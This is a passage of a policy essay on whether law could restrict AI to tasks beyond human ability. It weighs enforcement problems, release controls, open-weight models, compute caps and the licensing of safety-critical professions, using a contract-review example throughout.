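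If speed counts as ability, the test would permit almost any large job, including reading the radiologist's ten thousand films. Otherwise, it forbids the contract review, even though few companies could assemble 500 lawyers by evening. Burnell and colleagues recommend measuring speed but leave it out of their ten areas because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Leaving it out is reasonable for measuring intelligence, but a legislator would still have to decide whether speed counts.

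The speed and cost of AI and human work are hard to compare fairly. Margondai and colleagues note that the widely repeated claim that AI does professional tasks about a hundred times faster and more cheaply leaves out the work of writing instructions and checking results. If the AI flags 1,000 of the contracts and lawyers spend half an hour on each, the checking takes 500 hours, which would occupy 50 lawyers through the night. If the job includes that check, the AI can't finish it alone by morning either.

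A regulator could settle all of this by setting the human standard itself, for example a licensed contract lawyer with a law library, no AI and as much time as the work normally takes. The AI would then clearly be barred from reviewing the 10,000 contracts. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI in chemistry and biology, already calls for developers to state how much time and what resources the people in a comparison had. But the regulator would have to set a great many such standards. One benchmark that Margondai and colleagues describe has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, which is a small part of what a general-purpose model can attempt.

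### Steps within a task

Tasks beyond human ability usually contain steps that people can do. To review thousands of contracts, for example, an AI has to turn scanned pages into text, find the important clauses, compare them with standard wording and judge the risk in each. A lawyer can do all of that. She would be much less likely than the AI to notice that 400 contracts with different suppliers all let the supplier withdraw if the same port closes, because she can't keep thousands of documents in mind at once.

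Under a strict reading, the AI may look for that pattern but may not read the contracts. People would have to spend most of the 5,000 hours reading them before the AI could start, so in practice the rule forbids using the AI for the job at all. The problem is worse for a general-purpose model, because even its most original answer consists of sentences and calculations that a person could have produced.

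Under a lenient reading of the rule, AI may do a whole job if any part of it is beyond human ability. Companies could then make any job qualify by adding such a part. For example, a company that wanted AI to write its routine letters could also ask it to predict, from a million old letters, which customers will complain.

A compromise would let the AI do ordinary steps if the permitted step would be impractical without them. This works for small jobs, such as letting an AI that has found a new proof also write it up. It fails for the contracts, because people could read them in two and a half years, and whether that is "impractical" again depends on whether speed and cost count. Another option, as in mammography, is to let the AI do everything while lawyers review a random 5% of the contracts unaided, which would take 250 hours. The rule would then set a minimum amount of human practice and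 would no longer depend on whether people could do the task.

### A line that moves

The boundary between permitted and forbidden work also shifts over time. Like a Fitts list, a test that compares performance gives machines more work as they improve. Margondai and colleagues found that where AI has overtaken experts, it has often gone from well below their level to matching or beating them in one to two years. By the time a regulator had run a comparison, consulted the public and issued a rule, the result could easily be out of date.

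The strict ability test permits more automation only when people lose skill. Suppose a regulator decides that lawyers "can" find hidden liabilities if at least half of them pass a test without AI. This year 60% pass, so AI may not do the work. Ten years later only 48% pass, so AI may do it. Lawyers then stop practising the skill, and the pass rate falls to 20%. The rule has allowed the loss of skill it was meant to prevent, and it gives the regulator no grounds for taking the work back from AI.

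A rule that everyone obeyed would keep lawyers practicing their skills, so something else would have to start that decline. Lawyers might use AI secretly, or students who relied on chatbots at school might arrive at law firms with weaker reading skills. The rule also gives employers who want to automate the work a reason to train lawyers less, because these employers gain when lawyers fail the test.

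Fixing the standard at the scores of lawyers who took the test in 2026 would remove that incentive. The regulator would have to keep the questions secret, because AI models can learn published ones in training. A fixed standard also would not cover new kinds of work, such as reviewing contracts that two companies' AI agents have negotiated with each other.

### Permitting nearly everything or nearly nothing

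Burnell and colleagues describe a possible future model that scores in the 99th percentile in all ten areas, which means it matches or beats almost everyone in their sample. If the rule defined human ability by comparing people's performance with the model's, it would let this model do nearly all mental work. People would then stop practising that work just when AI had become hardest for them to check.

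If the rule barred a general-purpose model from every task that people can do at all, it would forbid nearly everything, because someone could do almost any mental work given unlimited time. The model could attempt famous open problems but not fill in a form. This version of the rule would keep people in practice, but they would lose nearly all the ordinary benefits of AI.

A legislature could try an intermediate standard, such as permitting AI only where it makes less than a tenth as many errors as experts. That would delay the handover of work, but a model that kept improving would eventually pass the test wherever experts make many errors. It might never pass where experts make almost none, however cheap and reliable it became. The threshold also has little to do with how well people can catch the AI's remaining errors.

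### Who would see a forbidden request

Even if legislators agreed on a definition of tasks beyond human ability, a general-purpose model could still receive both permitted and forbidden requests. For example, a lawyer might ask a chatbot to summarise a lease and then, in the same window, to look for patterns across 10,000 leases. The ability test would forbid the summary but might permit the search.

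The company that runs the chatbot can see both requests, but it doesn't know what each user can do. A tenant who can't follow her lease might ask for the same summary as the lawyer. If the law is based on each user's ability, the company may give the summary to the tenant but not to the lawyer. If it is based on what an expert could do, the company must refuse the tenant because a lawyer could have helped her, even though she may not be able to afford one.

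If a company handled a billion requests a day, an automatic filter that sorted 99% of them correctly would still get ten million wrong. The filter would also have to read confidential legal and medical documents. Users could often fool it by rewording their requests. Someone who wanted one lease reviewed, for instance, could add a pile of irrelevant papers and ask for patterns across all of them.

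Employers can log what their staff do on office computers but not on private phones, and they have the most to gain from ignoring violations. A regulator would usually see only the finished summary, as with AI-written code.

### Controls on release

Governments find it easier to control which models companies release. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that invited developers to let the government assess their most capable models before release. A classified benchmarking process determines which models the order covers, according to Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. The government gets up to 30 days to assess each model, down from 90 in an earlier proposal. The order explicitly created no mandatory licence, and Just Security noted that the government could not lawfully have created one without authority from Congress.

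Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models, which returned on 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI then launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, and by 8 July the government had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* recounts these events and reports that the administration finalised its framework in August but did not publish it. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that it was still unclear which models the framework covers.

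A government can therefore hold back a large domestic company's model within days. But these controls determine which models are released and which customers get them early, not which tasks the models are used for. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models. A customer with access could use GPT-5.6 to summarise a lease as easily as to search for patterns. To enforce an ability test at release, a government would have to keep every general-purpose model off the market, which would also prevent the work that only AI can do.

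Open-weight models weaken release controls further. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone with enough computing power can download and run it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached its score on an index of test results. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, and the best closed model scored 368. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, which uses a different index, puts the average lag since January at four months.

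The lag could be longer for a particular kind of work, since both indexes combine many tests. The largest open models also need expensive hardware, so many law firms would have to rent it, and a regulator could make rules for the companies that rent it out. Developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, but *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. American law may limit what else the government can do. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that recent rulings have left it few ways to regulate these models.

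An ability test would be hard to enforce even if the lag were several years. It forbids automating work that people can do, and much of that work, such as summarising a lease, doesn't need anything close to the best model. People have already downloaded models that can do it, and no government can recall those copies. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that companies will increasingly use open models for repetitive automation, most of which the test would forbid.

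### Licences for products and professions

A regulator can see more of how AI is used when a company sells it for a particular purpose. The regulator could license contract-review software on condition that the program shows its findings only after a lawyer has recorded her own, and keeps a log that inspectors can read. The licence would not cover a lawyer who pastes the contract into an ordinary chatbot, and stricter conditions would give her more reason to do so.

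A rule for the legal profession would apply to a lawyer whichever model she used, including one she had downloaded. The licensing body can't see what she does in private, but it could test her without AI to check whether her skill had declined, and it could revoke her licence. Clients could still avoid the rule by giving their contracts to an AI instead of hiring a lawyer. Rules for a profession are therefore strongest where the law already requires a professional, as it does for flying an airliner or operating a reactor.

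### Rivalry between firms and between countries

Firms that obeyed an ability test would be at a competitive disadvantage. In the contract example, a law firm that obeys pays $500,000 for its lawyers' time. A rival that uses AI and has lawyers check the 1,000 flagged contracts pays $50,000 for the lawyers and perhaps $10,000 for the AI, so it saves $440,000. If inspectors catch one such job in a hundred, the fine has to exceed $44 million to make breaking the rule unprofitable on average.

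A company could also email its contracts to a country without the rule and have them reviewed there. Governments also worry about falling behind other countries. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the American release limits could slow domestic innovation and help Chinese developers sell competing models. OpenAI said at the time that such government control of access should not become the long-term default. In July, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported that analysts thought Moonshot's model could narrow the gap with the United States within "weeks". By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when it came out.

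Release limits put a country's lead in advanced AI at risk. An ability test would put the country at a greater disadvantage, because its companies would also lose the yearly savings from automating routine work. A treaty could remove the disadvantage in principle, but nobody could verify compliance. Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre, but they can't tell from outside whether the chips are being used to summarise leases or to search for patterns.

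### Limits on generality

Computing power is much easier to verify, so *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) bases its proposal on it. A few companies control the supply of advanced AI chips. Governments could require security features that check a chip's location and disable it unless someone renews its permit. Aguirre would cap the computing that goes into a model at 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, and its running speed at 10²⁰ operations a second, roughly what 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips can do.

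The caps are a backstop against AI far beyond human ability. Aguirre's other rules depend on how many of three properties a system has. A system is autonomous if it can carry out long tasks without much supervision, general if it can do many kinds of work, and intelligent if it matches human experts at what it does best.

| System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Strong in none of the three | No requirement | No requirement |
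| Strong in one | No requirement | Possibly a safety case, depending on the risk and use |
| Strong in two | Developer registers with a national authority | Authority approves a safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Authority approves a safety and security plan | Safety case guarantees a limit on the risk of major harm, with an off switch nobody can remove |
| Above either computing cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

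A safety case is a developer's evidence that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Developers of systems strong in all three properties would also face strict liability, which makes them pay for harm even if they were not careless. They could return to ordinary liability by showing that a system was weak, narrow or barely able to act without a person.

These limits permit almost the opposite of what the ability test permits. Aguirre would allow general-purpose systems at about human level, and those could review contracts. Lawyers might then lose the practice that keeps them skilled, even if every developer obeyed the rules. But people would not have to oversee a general-purpose system far more capable than they are, which Bainbridge called impossible. Aguirre's limits therefore do more to preserve oversight of the most powerful AI than to preserve everyday skill.

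Aguirre acknowledges that his plan would delay cures for diseases, which he calls "a real cost". He also expects the caps to weaken. He cites a study in which the computing needed for a given level of image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same held for the most capable models, a developer could match today's results after three years with a sixteenth of the computing, so the training cap would have to fall to about 6 × 10²⁵ operations to have the same effect. The plan also depends on the United States and China each deciding against building superintelligence. When Aguirre wrote in March 2025, he hoped to stop systems strong in all three properties before they existed. Some of today's agents arguably fit that description already, so his rules might now force companies to withdraw products that people use every day.

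Inverted Passion's *A proposal to prevent job losses from AGI* suggests limiting generality directly. Governments would score AI models on the kinds of mental ability that psychologists measure in adults, bar deployment of any model that scores above a threshold, and revise the measure every quarter. Narrow AI would remain legal, and people would "fill the generality gap".

A developer could stay under such a threshold by leaving a model weak in one measured area, or by selling twenty narrow tools instead of one general model. Developers can weaken a model selectively. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write exploits (programs that take advantage of security flaws) before releasing its weights. Removing the ability to review contracts would be harder, because contract review draws on reading and reasoning that a useful model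 needs for almost everything else. Aguirre also advises regulators to assume that users of widely available models will remove any safeguard they can.

### Narrow tools

A regulator could instead allow only single-purpose tools for certain kinds of work. A law firm, for example, might use a program that only compares contract clauses. This would make enforcement much easier, because inspectors would only have to compare the program with lawyers on one task. If the tool weakened its users' skills, the loss would probably be limited to that task.

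Narrow tools can still take away practice, as autopilots and the Finnish company's accounting software did. They may also be worse at the job than general-purpose models. Aguirre counts AI as narrow only if its developers designed and trained it for a fixed and quite limited set of tasks. A general-purpose model told to discuss only contracts would not meet that definition, while a program trained only on contracts might lack the business knowledge needed to determine why a clause is dangerous. Aguirre notes a similar difficulty with self-driving cars, because driving reliably takes wide knowledge of the world even though it looks like a narrow task.

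He suggests devoting half of a model's computing power to general training and half to a specialty. That would recover some accuracy, but the model would have near-human general ability, so the regulator would again have to worry about what else people used it for.

### Rules for safety-critical professions

The most practical way to fix the rule is to drop the ability test for most work and make rules only for professions in which mistakes can kill. Licensing exams in these professions already specify what a person must be able to do, with what tools and in what time. A regulator only has to ask whether a particular operator can handle a coolant leak at a reactor, not whether people in general can. The standard also doesn't change when AI improves, and if operators' skills decline, more of them fail the exam, but no additional tasks are opened to automation.

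Regulators could reserve a few tasks in such a profession or require a minimum of practice without AI. They could enforce either rule without reading anyone's chatbot requests. Everyone else could use general-purpose models freely, so the company with 10,000 contracts would still get its answer by morning.

This approach would leave skill unprotected everywhere else. Contract lawyers might lose theirs, and so might software engineers, who usually need no licence even though a bug in a hospital's systems can kill. The people who test new AI models for dangerous behaviour also have no licensing exam, and they must find errors in the most capable AI there is. To bring them under such a rule, people would have to agree on what these testers must be able to do unaided and write an exam for it. That would be difficult, but far easier than sorting every request to a chatbot.
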